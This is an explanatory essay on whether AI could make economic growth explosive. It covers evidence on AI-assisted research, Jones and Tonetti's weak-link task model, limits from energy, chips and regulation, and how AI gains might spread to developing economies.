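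Faster invention might even weaken the incentive to invent. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe an economy in which AI does the first part of each innovation, people have to finish it, and each new product replaces the last. As AI speeds up the first part, each product has less time to earn a profit. In the extreme case, firms stop paying people to finish innovations and growth fades. The objection is much weaker if AI can do both parts cheaply, or if governments pay for research.

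### Does AI already speed up research?

Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from AI developers' reports on their own work. In the document that accompanied the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its staff thought Claude made them about four times as productive. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People are poor judges of such gains. A METR experiment in 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the experiment is a reason to treat self-reported figures with caution.

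Anthropic also counted the lines of code that each engineer added to its software per day, which rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This shows that AI has taken over much of the writing of code, but research output may not have risen as much. AI may write longer programs than people would, and researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results.

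A more direct test compared choices made by Claude and by human researchers during AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. This is evidence of progress in judgement, which many people expected to remain a human strength for longer. But choosing well once is easier than directing a project for months, when early mistakes affect later work.

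OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for running AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds the work valuable. However, the share started from a low level, and because it measures AI use, it doesn't show how much more the researchers are discovering.

On tests with a clear measure of success, leading models generally do better than people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run faster or solve a similar problem, but they fail most complex debugging tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to make progress come in spurts. If AI improves one part of a training process, progress speeds up until the parts it can't improve take most of the time. For example, doubling the speed of a step that takes half of the total time cuts the total by a quarter, but no improvement to that step can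 cut the original total by more than half.

Mathematics suits AI particularly well because others can check a proof without repeating the search for it. A small example is the proof of the condition for explosive growth. The original, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, contained a mistake, which the economist Philip Trammell found and corrected. Charles Jones had long suspected that a simpler proof existed, and in December 2025 he gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which produced one. Jones calls the new proof elegant and wishes he had found it in 2017.

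Jones had already stated the problem precisely and knew the answer was true, so ChatGPT did only one part of the research. AI has since proved famous open conjectures, which shows that it can do more than repeat what people have already discovered. These proofs are weaker evidence about total research output, because most research that raises productivity involves materials, machines, patients or customers as well as reasoning.

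Even a large gain across all research would not by itself make growth explosive. Suppose AI doubled the world's research effort once, and the effort then went back to growing at its old rate. Technology would at first advance twice as fast, but its pace would gradually return to its old rate as new ideas became harder to find. With β at 3, technology would end up 26 percent more advanced than without the doubling. Growth stays faster only if AI keeps adding to research effort year after year, and explosive growth requires the feedback loop to sustain those additions.

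## How unautomated tasks and physical limits could hold growth back

A feedback loop between machines and ideas can't run faster than its slowest essential step, and people still do many of the essential steps. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could. Charles Jones points out in the May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and cheaper readings make the other parts more valuable.

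Economists call tasks that limit output "weak links". They also cause Baumol's cost disease, in which slowly improving services take up a growing share of spending. Electricity, chips and legal permission can limit output too, even where machines could do all the work.

### What free software would add to output

The most detailed attempt to measure how much weak links matter comes from two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, total output Y combines the outputs of many tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

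Y^(−ρ) = a₁ × Y₁^(−ρ) + a₂ × Y₂^(−ρ) + …, where ρ = (1 − σ) / σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and the a's are fixed weights. Either machines or people can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. When σ is below 1, ρ is positive, so a task with a very large output adds almost nothing to the right-hand side, and the scarce tasks determine the total.

With σ at 0.5 and two equally important tasks, the equation becomes 1/Y = 0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂. If both tasks start at 1, so does total output. Doubling the first task raises the total to 1.33, and multiplying it by ten raises the total to 1.82. Even an infinite amount of the first task raises the total only to 2.

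The same reasoning gives a general formula. In competitive markets, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that task's share of spending. If some tasks with a combined share s become infinitely productive, their terms fall to zero and the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − s times its old value. Therefore:

(Y(new) / Y(old))^(−ρ) = 1 − s

Y(new) / Y(old) = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. About two thirds of output goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer, so this work's share of output, s, is one third. The table shows how much output would rise if either software or this cognitive work became infinitely productive.

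| σ | Software | All cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 percent | 19 percent |
| 0.5 | 2.0 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.75 | 6.2 percent | 238 percent |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, AI that did a third of the economy's work perfectly and at no cost would make people only about a fifth richer. (Their March 2026 draft gives 18 percent for cognitive work at this σ, but the formula gives 19.)

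That result is too pessimistic as a long-run estimate, because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed. The people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing in it. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, the labour in those jobs would double. With σ at 0.3, ρ is 2.33, and output would rise to:

(1/3 + 1/3 × 2^(−2.33))^(−0.43) = 1.48

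The gain is then 48 percent instead of 19. Accountants need time to retrain as electricians, so the lower figure may be a better guide to the first few years.

Moving workers to the remaining tasks matters even more when machines do nearly everything. Imagine 20 people who each do one of 20 essential tasks. If machines take over 19 of the tasks at no cost, all 20 people can do the last one, and output rises at least 20-fold. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take about 11 years. After that, output could grow only as fast as people became more numerous or better at the last task. An essential task that machines can never do therefore rules out endless explosive growth, but still allows a decade of it if machines take over everything else quickly and cheaply enough.

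Weak links also make losses larger than gains. With σ at 0.3, infinite software would raise output by 0.9 percent, but losing nine tenths of all software would cut output by about half. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones warns of a related danger, that someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Such harm could come long before most of the economic benefits, which depend on machines taking over most of the other links.

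### How easily can one task replace another?

σ matters more than anything else in the table, but nobody has measured it directly. Economists have instead measured how easily firms replace labour with capital. Gechert and colleagues reviewed many studies in 2022 and put that elasticity at 0.3 on average. Young found 0.4 to 0.5 in 2025, and Oberfield and Raval found 0.5 to 0.7 in 2021.

Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on σ. When wages rise, a firm can use more machines in the tasks machines already do and can also hand new tasks to machines. The measured elasticity includes both responses, while σ covers only the first. This is a good argument for choosing a value near the bottom of the range, but it doesn't establish how near. If σ were 0.7, free cognitive work would raise output by 158 percent, even if nobody changed jobs.

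Spending on computers gives some independent evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it. In American private business, the share of income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. The fall fits a σ below 1. The earlier rise also fits if computers were spreading to new tasks, but this evidence isn't precise enough to tell whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7.

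Jones seems to have moved towards an even lower value of σ. According to Conversable Economist, the version of the essay published in summer 2026 has an example in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, this time half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that result only if σ is 0.2.

### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti also used their model to work out what automation has contributed to American growth since 1950. The switch from a worker to a machine adds nothing by itself. A firm makes the switch when the two cost the same, so it saves no money that day. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. In the model:

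growth of total factor productivity = baseline + capital's share of income × (growth of machine productivity − growth of human productivity)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at the tasks they do, plus everything unrelated to automation.

To separate the two parts, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, but no such data existed. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. The estimated automated share for private business as a whole rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. This implies that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

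As machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, which raises output per worker. With σ at 0.3, this effect equals 1.7 / 0.7, or 2.4 percent a year. Labour's part of productivity growth in the model was only 2.3 percent a year, so the baseline estimate of how fast people themselves improved is −0.1 percent. Jones and Tonetti find this less strange than it sounds, because a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate was in 1950. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

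They then calculated what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the third of tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42 percent, and further progress in them would have added little to growth. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

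The 87 percent depends on two uncertain inputs, σ and the pace of automation. With σ at 0.1 it falls to 57 percent. With σ at 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, which would mean that productivity fell for 73 years while machines kept getting better. This implausible result suggests that σ is lower than 0.5 or that ChatGPT overestimated how quickly firms automated. If the true pace was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation mattered much.

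In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti attributed essentially all productivity growth since 1950 to automation, though they called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde (2026) summarizes a seminar Jones and Tonetti gave in February and puts automation's share of past growth at around half. Automation was probably a major source of growth, but its exact share is unsettled.

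### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then added the feedback loop between output and research to their model and ran it forward from 2020. In the model, new ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so machines take over more and more tasks. Unless stated otherwise, the growth rates below are for US output per person and come from the draft of 29 March 2026.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2.0 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per head in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines eventually do every task makes no visible difference for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines take over everything. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth instead falls towards 0.5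 percent, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

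These numbers have changed with each version. In January, the gain in income by 2060 was 19 percent instead of 13. Jones's May slides show somewhat faster growth than the March draft in both cases, and the highest figure marked for the second case is 13 percent. The blog Bayesian Investor, which discusses a later version of the paper, dates that figure to 2040, so the newest estimate for that year is 13 percent, not 10.

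In the second simulation, American output per head grows by more than 4 percent a year from 2020, but actual total American output grew by only 2.1 percent in 2025. The simulation's dates make more sense as years counted from whenever such rapid progress begins. Growth would then approach 10 percent after about 20 years and become explosive in the two decades after that.

The two futures differ so much because the first is very close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback loop with a number that, like γ in the earlier condition for explosive growth, has to exceed 1. It is 0.95 in the first simulation and 2.06 in the second. They also give an approximation:

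strength ≈ (growth of human productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

With human productivity growing by 0.5 percent, an automation rate of 1.7 percent, σ at 0.3 and total growth of 3 percent, the result is about 0.98. Automating 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7 would raise it to 1.12. The forecast of slow growth for the next few decades is therefore fairly robust, but the model is a much weaker guide to whether growth eventually explodes.

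### Will the last human tasks last?

Critics have mostly accepted that weak links limit growth, but they question how long people will remain the weak links. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that little in the model is specific to AI. The model assumes that each new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task. Real firms would direct research at the tasks that hold them back, because a machine that could do a nurse's job would earn far more than a slightly better spreadsheet.

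This incentive has existed for decades, as care and teaching have become more expensive. Any firm that automated them would have grown rich, but none has managed it, so a large reward isn't enough. Coey's argument is stronger if AI makes automating such tasks technically possible for the first time.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that firms can increase by investing in AI. This changes little by itself, because Jones and Tonetti already treat any new way of doing a task with machines as a rise in machine productivity, and a digital worker is a machine in that sense. The results could change, however, if AI automates tasks faster than earlier machines did. A single AI system can take over parts of thousands of jobs as soon as it becomes good enough, whereas a mechanical loom took over only weaving.

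Coey also objects that the model assigns each task either to a machine or to a person, although many people use AI to do their own work better. If AI helped a kindergarten teacher look after more children equally well, that weak link would become stronger. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year at the tasks they still do, a figure they chose by introspection. Raising it to 1.5 percent would triple long-run growth in the case where some tasks always need people.

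Peter McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He thinks robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, after which σ will hardly matter because people will no longer be the weak links. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that the economy needs to grow.

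The approximation for the strength of the loop partly supports McCluskey. Lowering σ to 0.2 reduces the strength to about 0.88, but doubling the automation rate as well raises it to 1.58. Faster automation can outweigh a stronger weak-link effect, as Davidson and colleagues also found. McCluskey is also right that the historical data can't show a recent break, since the series that Jones and Tonetti used end between 2017 and 2023.

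His date for capable robots is much harder to support. It rests largely on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which mostly concern software, and on the claim that physical work will follow the same pattern. Driverless cars suggest that robots could take longer to spread. They completed a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005, but more than 20 years later most cars still have a human driver. Other robots may spread faster, because driving has stricter safety requirements than much factory work, but five years would be extraordinarily fast for machines that also have to be built and installed.

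### Energy, chips and experiments

Machines that could do every human task would still need materials and power. The historian Ian Morris, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), says that the world lacks the resources to produce 30 times as much with current methods. At 3.5 percent annual growth, output would take about a century to reach that level, which leaves time to find other methods, but at 30 percent it would take only 13 years.

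The formula for weak links gives a rough idea of how energy could limit output. Energy made up less than 4 percent of a typical firm's costs in the 1970s. Suppose its share is 4 percent, σ is 0.3 and the supply of energy can't grow at all. Everything else then has a share of 96 percent, and even infinite amounts of it would raise output only to:

(1 / 0.04)^0.43 = 4.0 times its present level

If energy stayed fixed while everything else doubled, output would still rise by 88 percent. If everything else increased tenfold, output would rise only 3.8-fold, and energy would take up about nine tenths of all spending. Long before that, high prices would lead people to save energy and build more power stations, and the same machines that raised output could help to build them. Energy is therefore more likely to slow explosive growth than to prevent growth. But growth of 30 percent a year could last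 only if energy supply and energy efficiency together improved by nearly as much each year. McCluskey also expects energy to be among the main limits on growth once people are no longer a limit.

*Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that food and housing pose a similar problem. The comparison is less exact, because people who are 30 times as rich don't eat 30 times as much. They would spend most of the extra income on other things, some of which might need little land or material.

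Chips limit AI more directly, since they determine how many AI workers can run at once. Jones's February slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* give the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines as an example of a weak link. Manufacturers can't print the most advanced chips without them, however good the chip designs are. Computing power has still grown rapidly, with the stock of AI chips growing about 3.3-fold a year. Even if that growth slowed to 30 percent a year, a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency would make the number of AI workers grow almost fourfold a year. A chip shortage would matter most if gains in software efficiency also slowed.

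Physical experiments are harder to speed up than calculations. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2025) accepted that research sometimes has to wait for experiments, but noted that AI could help to design them, evaluate the results and choose what to test next. For example, if a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, AI can't shorten that time, but it can pick better drugs to test. If one drug in ten currently succeeds, perfect choices would give ten times as many new drugs from the same number of trials. That gain could happen only once. After that, progress would depend on running more trials or finding substitutes for them, such as reliable simulations of the human body.

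### Would there be enough customers?

The Foundation for American Innovation adds an objection based on demand. Output counts towards GDP only if somebody buys it, and people have only 24 hours a day to consume things. If a pizzeria gets more efficient as it grows, its customers still eventually tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers. New ideas about pizza may not help hamburger makers. Increasing returns in one firm then don't add up to increasing returns for the whole economy.

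Limited appetite for existing goods is a weak argument against growth in general, since people have kept finding new things to buy for two centuries. It is a stronger argument against growth of 30 percent a year, because new products and habits would have to appear ten times as fast. Investment could make up for weak consumer demand for a time, since machines that build more machines count as output even if consumers buy nothing extra. But the boom would end in a slump if investors stopped believing that people would eventually want what the machines make.

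### Regulation and public opposition

Laws can preserve weak links that technology would otherwise remove. If a doctor has to approve every prescription, for example, the number of doctors limits the number of prescriptions, however well AI can diagnose patients. In the model, such a rule has the same effect as a task that no machine can do. Governments may have good reasons for these rules, especially while AI systems still make serious mistakes, but they can repeal them, unlike physical limits.

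Very fast growth would give many people a reason to want such rules. In AEI's *The end of work not yet maybe not ever*, the economist Ben Jones argues that growth of 30 percent a year would make existing equipment and skills worthless at unprecedented speed, and that their owners would probably try to block it. The people who lose from a new technology are often easier to organise than those who gain, because each has more at stake. But a country that held AI back would fall behind others that didn't, and governments care about that for both military and economic reasons.

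On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

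Developers can avoid a local ban by building elsewhere, so these votes are more likely to raise costs and cause delays than to cap the number of data centres. State or national limits would be much harder to avoid. The votes took place while growth was still ordinary, and they concerned the buildings' side effects rather than job losses. In a survey described in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, economists repeatedly named limits on energy and data-centre construction as reasons why even very capable AI might not raise output quickly.

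In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu made the case for explosive growth and assessed nine objections to it, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They judged most of the objections unlikely to be decisive and considered explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour. However, they thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because they could not tell how strictly governments would regulate AI or how severe the physical bottlenecks would be.

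## How gains would spread from the leading economies to the rest of the world

Most models of AI and growth describe the United States, but the slowdown since 1950 concerns the whole world. Many countries far from the frontier would also have to grow faster for world growth to return to its Golden Age rate.

### From American growth to world growth

If one country grows faster and nothing else changes, world growth rises by the increase multiplied by that country's share of world output. American output was about 31 trillion dollars in 2025, or 26 percent of the world total at market exchange rates. With purchasing-power weights, which count poorer countries' output more heavily, the American share is only 15 percent. The table shows the effect of raising American growth by 2 percentage points, from 2.1 to 4.1 percent a year.

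| | Purchasing-power weights | Market-rate weights |
|---|---|---|
| World growth in 2025 | 3.5 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Added by 2 points of American growth | 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 points | 2 × 0.26 = 0.5 points |
| New world growth | 3.8 percent | 3.4 percent |
| Growth outside the United States in 2025 | 3.7 percent | 3.2 percent |
| Growth needed there for a world rate of 4.9 percent | 5.0 percent | 5.2 percent |

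Doubling American growth would close only a fifth to a quarter of the gap between current world growth and that of the Golden Age. If growth in the rest of the world did not speed up, the United States would have to grow by 10 or 11 percent a year to close the gap. American growth of 30 percent a year would at first raise world growth to only about 7.7 percent on purchasing-power weights. After ten years at that pace, the United States would produce more than 60 percent of world output, so world growth would be about 20 percent.

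A gain shared by all the rich countries would do more to restore world growth. The IMF put 2025 growth at 2.0 percent in advanced economies and 4.5 percent in developing ones, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If AI added 2 percentage points of growth in every advanced economy, developing economies would have to grow by 5.5 percent for world growth to recover fully. The World Bank estimates that their potential growth exceeded that in the 2000s, at 5.9 percent a year, but that was during China's boom, and the Bank expects 4.1 percent for the 2020s.

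### How gains cross borders

Gains would spread fastest through the use of AI services. A clinic in Nairobi can rent the same model over the internet as a hospital in Chicago. One of the experiments behind Acemoglu's low estimate for the United States studied customer-support agents, many of them in the Philippines. Their productivity rose by 15 percent on average, which the World Bank cites as evidence that the benefits aren't confined to rich countries. The country using the service keeps the value of the time saved, minus the fee it pays abroad.

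Firms that need their own machines have to import them, often with borrowed money. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models Latin American economies this way, with interest rates that include a premium for each country's risk. Workers in the model can move between formal and informal jobs, and each extra informal worker adds less output than the last. If imported AI pushes people out of formal firms, they crowd into less productive informal work, and the economy loses part of the gain from AI.

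AI investment raises growth in the countries that supply the equipment. If an American company spends 10 billion dollars on a data centre and 6 billion of that pays for imported servers, American output rises by 4 billion and output in the supplying countries by 6 billion. *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the IMF expects the large share of AI investment spent on imports to offset its boost to American growth. AI investment adds to growth in this way only while spending keeps rising.

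People in poorer countries sell services such as programming, bookkeeping and customer support to richer countries. AI could help them sell more, or their customers could use AI instead.

Postwar catch-up growth came mainly from copied methods, which usually take longest to spread. To reorganise around AI, a hospital has to change its staffing and records as well as buy software. Hospitals elsewhere can then copy what worked and avoid the failures.

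The catch-up formula used earlier assumes that faster growth at the frontier reaches other countries at once. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) instead has a delay for countries that import AI. In simplified form:

yearly change in A = ρ × (A(frontier) − A)

Here A is how effective the technology is in the importing country, and ρ is the share of the gap that closes each year. If the frontier grows at a steady rate g, the importing country eventually grows at the same rate, with A equal to ρ / (ρ + g) of the frontier level.

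In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by about 4 percent a year. If ρ is 4 percent and the same equation holds for productivity as a whole, then when growth at the frontier rises from 2 to 4 percent, the importing country's growth takes about 11 years to reach 3 percent. Its productivity falls relative to the frontier, from two thirds of the frontier level towards half. A lasting acceleration would eventually reach other countries, but they would fall further behind in the meantime.

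### How long earlier technologies took to spread

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that 166 countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended this work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and solar power, and estimated an average lag of 41 years.

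They also estimated how intensively developing economies use each technology compared with advanced ones, after allowing for income and for when the technology arrived. The last column of the table shows their estimates converted to percentages.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag, years | Intensity of use in developing economies, percent of advanced level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74 |
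| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

Lags in adopting new technologies have shrunk greatly, but intensity of use has not improved comparably. Across all the technologies, developing economies reach 53 percent of the level in advanced economies. Fink and colleagues see mobile networks as evidence that poorer countries can leap ahead with digital technology, but the figures count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. For personal computers and the internet, poorer countries are still at about half the level of advanced economies.

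Depth of use matters more for income than the date of first use. Comin and Mestieri (2013) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* that over two centuries poorer countries narrowed the gap in adoption dates but fell further behind in how widely they used each technology. In their model, these two changes together account for 80 percent of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820. *World Technology Usage Lags*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, covers ten major technologies in 185 countries and measures how many years earlier the United States had used each one as intensively. These lags are often as long as the lags in income.

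### Who uses AI now

AI has reached most countries within a few years. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI tool at least once in a given period. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), and the early 2026 figures come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The latest figures come from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). Microsoft calls the richer group of countries the "North" and the poorer group the "South".

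| Period | World, percent | North | South | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 |

The gap in AI use between the global North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the North's rate has stayed close to 1.8 times the South's. If the South kept up its pace of the past year, it would reach the North's current level in about four years, a very short lag by historical standards.

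The share of people using AI varies widely between countries. It was 73 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 64 percent in Singapore in the second quarter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it below 10 percent in many lower-income countries. The United States ranked only 21st, with 31 percent in the first quarter, so a country that invents a technology does not necessarily lead in using it. Microsoft bases the figures largely on data from its own software and adjusts them for differences between countries. It expects broader coverage in its next report to raise China's figure in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*.

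Internet access accounts for about half of the gap in AI use between the North and the South. THD's *L'IA se répand très vite, mais aggrave le clivage* reports, from Microsoft's data, that about 90 percent of people in the North use the internet, against 66 percent in the South. Dividing AI use by internet use shows that roughly 31 percent of internet users in the North use AI, against 23 percent in the South. Language is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for widely spoken languages. On a knowledge test in 14 languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, the gap between models' scores in English and in the other languages fell from about 10 points in 2024 to less than 1. But the World Bank warns that the languages of roughly half the world's people remain poorly represented in training data.

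Differences in intensity of use are much larger than differences in first use. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that India's share of Claude use was 0.27 times its share of the world's working-age population, and Nigeria's was 0.2 times. Claude is relatively expensive and many of its users are programmers, so other AI systems may have spread more evenly. Still, Claude use correlated strongly with income, and Anthropic warned that AI could reverse the convergence of recent decades if heavier users gain more from it.

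### Computers, chips and 32 economies

Computing capacity is more concentrated than AI use. Developing economies, including China, held less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity in mid-2025, although they produce about 60 percent of world output measured at purchasing-power parity. The World Bank puts low-income countries' share of capacity at less than 0.1 percent.

For now, a lack of computers need not prevent poorer countries from using AI. B360's *World Bank warns developing countries to embrace AI or be left behind* (2026) quotes Indermit Gill of the World Bank as saying that they don't need large models or big data centres to benefit. Location would matter more if machines did most of the world's work. When an AI in Virginia does the bookkeeping for a firm in Ghana, the firm's payment counts towards American output. Explosive growth could then be concentrated in the places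 with the computers, even if people everywhere used the AI.

Imports and exports of AI equipment are also concentrated in a few countries. The IMF found that the United States and China accounted for more than 75 percent of net AI-related imports in 2025. Taiwan and South Korea supplied almost two thirds of the increase in computing hardware trade, according to Business Standard (2026).

In October 2026 the IMF also reported that 32 economies accounted for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April. This count needs careful interpretation because a few large economies always supply most of world growth. China and India alone account for nearly half of the 3.1 percent expected in 2026. The count also falls when other economies shrink. Their losses reduce total growth, so fewer growing economies are needed to make up 95 percent of it.

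War explains much of the change since April. The IMF expected output to fall by more than 10 percent in Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar, and lowered its forecasts for 47 percent of economies. The Global Times reports that the strongest performers had close ties to the AI hardware industry and little exposure to the energy shock. Energy importers without such ties, including many low-income countries, fared worst. AI has therefore made growth more uneven, but the fall from 54 to 32 doesn't measure its effect separately.

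### How much would poorer countries gain?

AI can so far do more of an office worker's job than a farmer's, and a smaller share of workers in poorer countries have office jobs. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings of how much AI could help in each occupation with employment data for 141 countries. Office and other knowledge work makes up 61 percent of jobs in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique, where 73 percent of workers farm. The share of white-collar workers explains 91 percent of the variation between countries in how much AI could help their workers.

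White-collar jobs pay better than most, so their share of wages is a better guide to their share of output than their share of employment. These jobs account for 74 percent of wages in the United States and 30 percent in India. If AI helped only in these jobs, and Indian firms adopted it as widely and saved as much labour per task as American firms, India's gain under the task formula would be about 40 percent of the American gain. If the American gain were 0.7 percentage points a year, as Aghion and Bunel estimate, India's would be 0.3 points.

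Other methods give similar results. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues built an IMF model in which countries differ in their exposure to AI, preparedness for it and access to it. They found that the effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries, and that better preparation and access would probably not close the whole gap. A Bank for International Settlements study by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, which used data on 16 industries in 56 economies, also found larger short-run benefits in advanced economies. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) also points to weak infrastructure, expensive finance and a lack of knowledge-intensive services in poorer countries.

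If growth rose by 0.7 percentage points a year in advanced economies and by half as much in developing economies as a group, world growth would rise by about 0.5 points, using purchasing-power weights. That would be enough for an offset but far too little for a recovery. But these estimates are mostly based on existing jobs, so they leave out the possibility that AI supplies expertise a country has never had.

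### The threat to exports

Japan, South Korea and China caught up partly by selling factory goods to richer countries. India and the Philippines have done something similar with services. These countries won orders because their wages were low, and they used the export earnings to buy machinery from abroad. If an AI system can answer a customer's call for a few cents, a low-wage country loses that advantage. Cheap robots could also remove it in clothing and electronics manufacturing.

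The 15 percent productivity gain among support agents could affect jobs in different ways. If demand stayed the same, call centres could handle the same work with 13 percent fewer agents. If lower prices brought in 15 percent more work, nobody would have to lose a job. But if AI took over the calls completely, more work wouldn't help the agents. Murugan and colleagues expect large-scale adoption to disrupt India and the Philippines disproportionately because of their large call-centre industries.

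Only 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at direct risk from AI, and the risk is more than three times as high in rich countries, according to a World Bank announcement reprinted by Premier Media (2026). But losing export industries could do more damage than the job losses alone, because exporters often bring in foreign methods that other local firms copy.

Murugan and colleagues say that current data are too limited to study AI's effects on wages or employment across many countries. The case that AI is already destroying the export route therefore rests on what AI could do, with little measurement of actual losses. In manufacturing, AI has so far increased exports from countries that supply AI hardware, such as Malaysia and Thailand. But few of the poorest countries can make this equipment, and the orders depend on the investment boom.

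Countries that export workers face a related risk. Migrants from Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador send home money equal to about 25 percent of their countries' output, and more than 80 percent of that money comes from the United States. If AI cut these payments by a tenth, households would lose income worth about 2.5 percent of national output, even if no local firm had adopted AI.

### Cheap expertise and faster catch-up

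The hopeful case is that AI could help make up for the shortage of experts in poor countries. A village with no agronomist has more to gain from advice by phone than a region with hundreds. The World Bank cites chat apps that help farmers identify crop diseases, tutoring for students and support for health workers in remote areas. Small models that run on phones with poor connections could do some of this. In some occupations, AI has also helped less experienced workers most, which should favour countries with few trained specialists.

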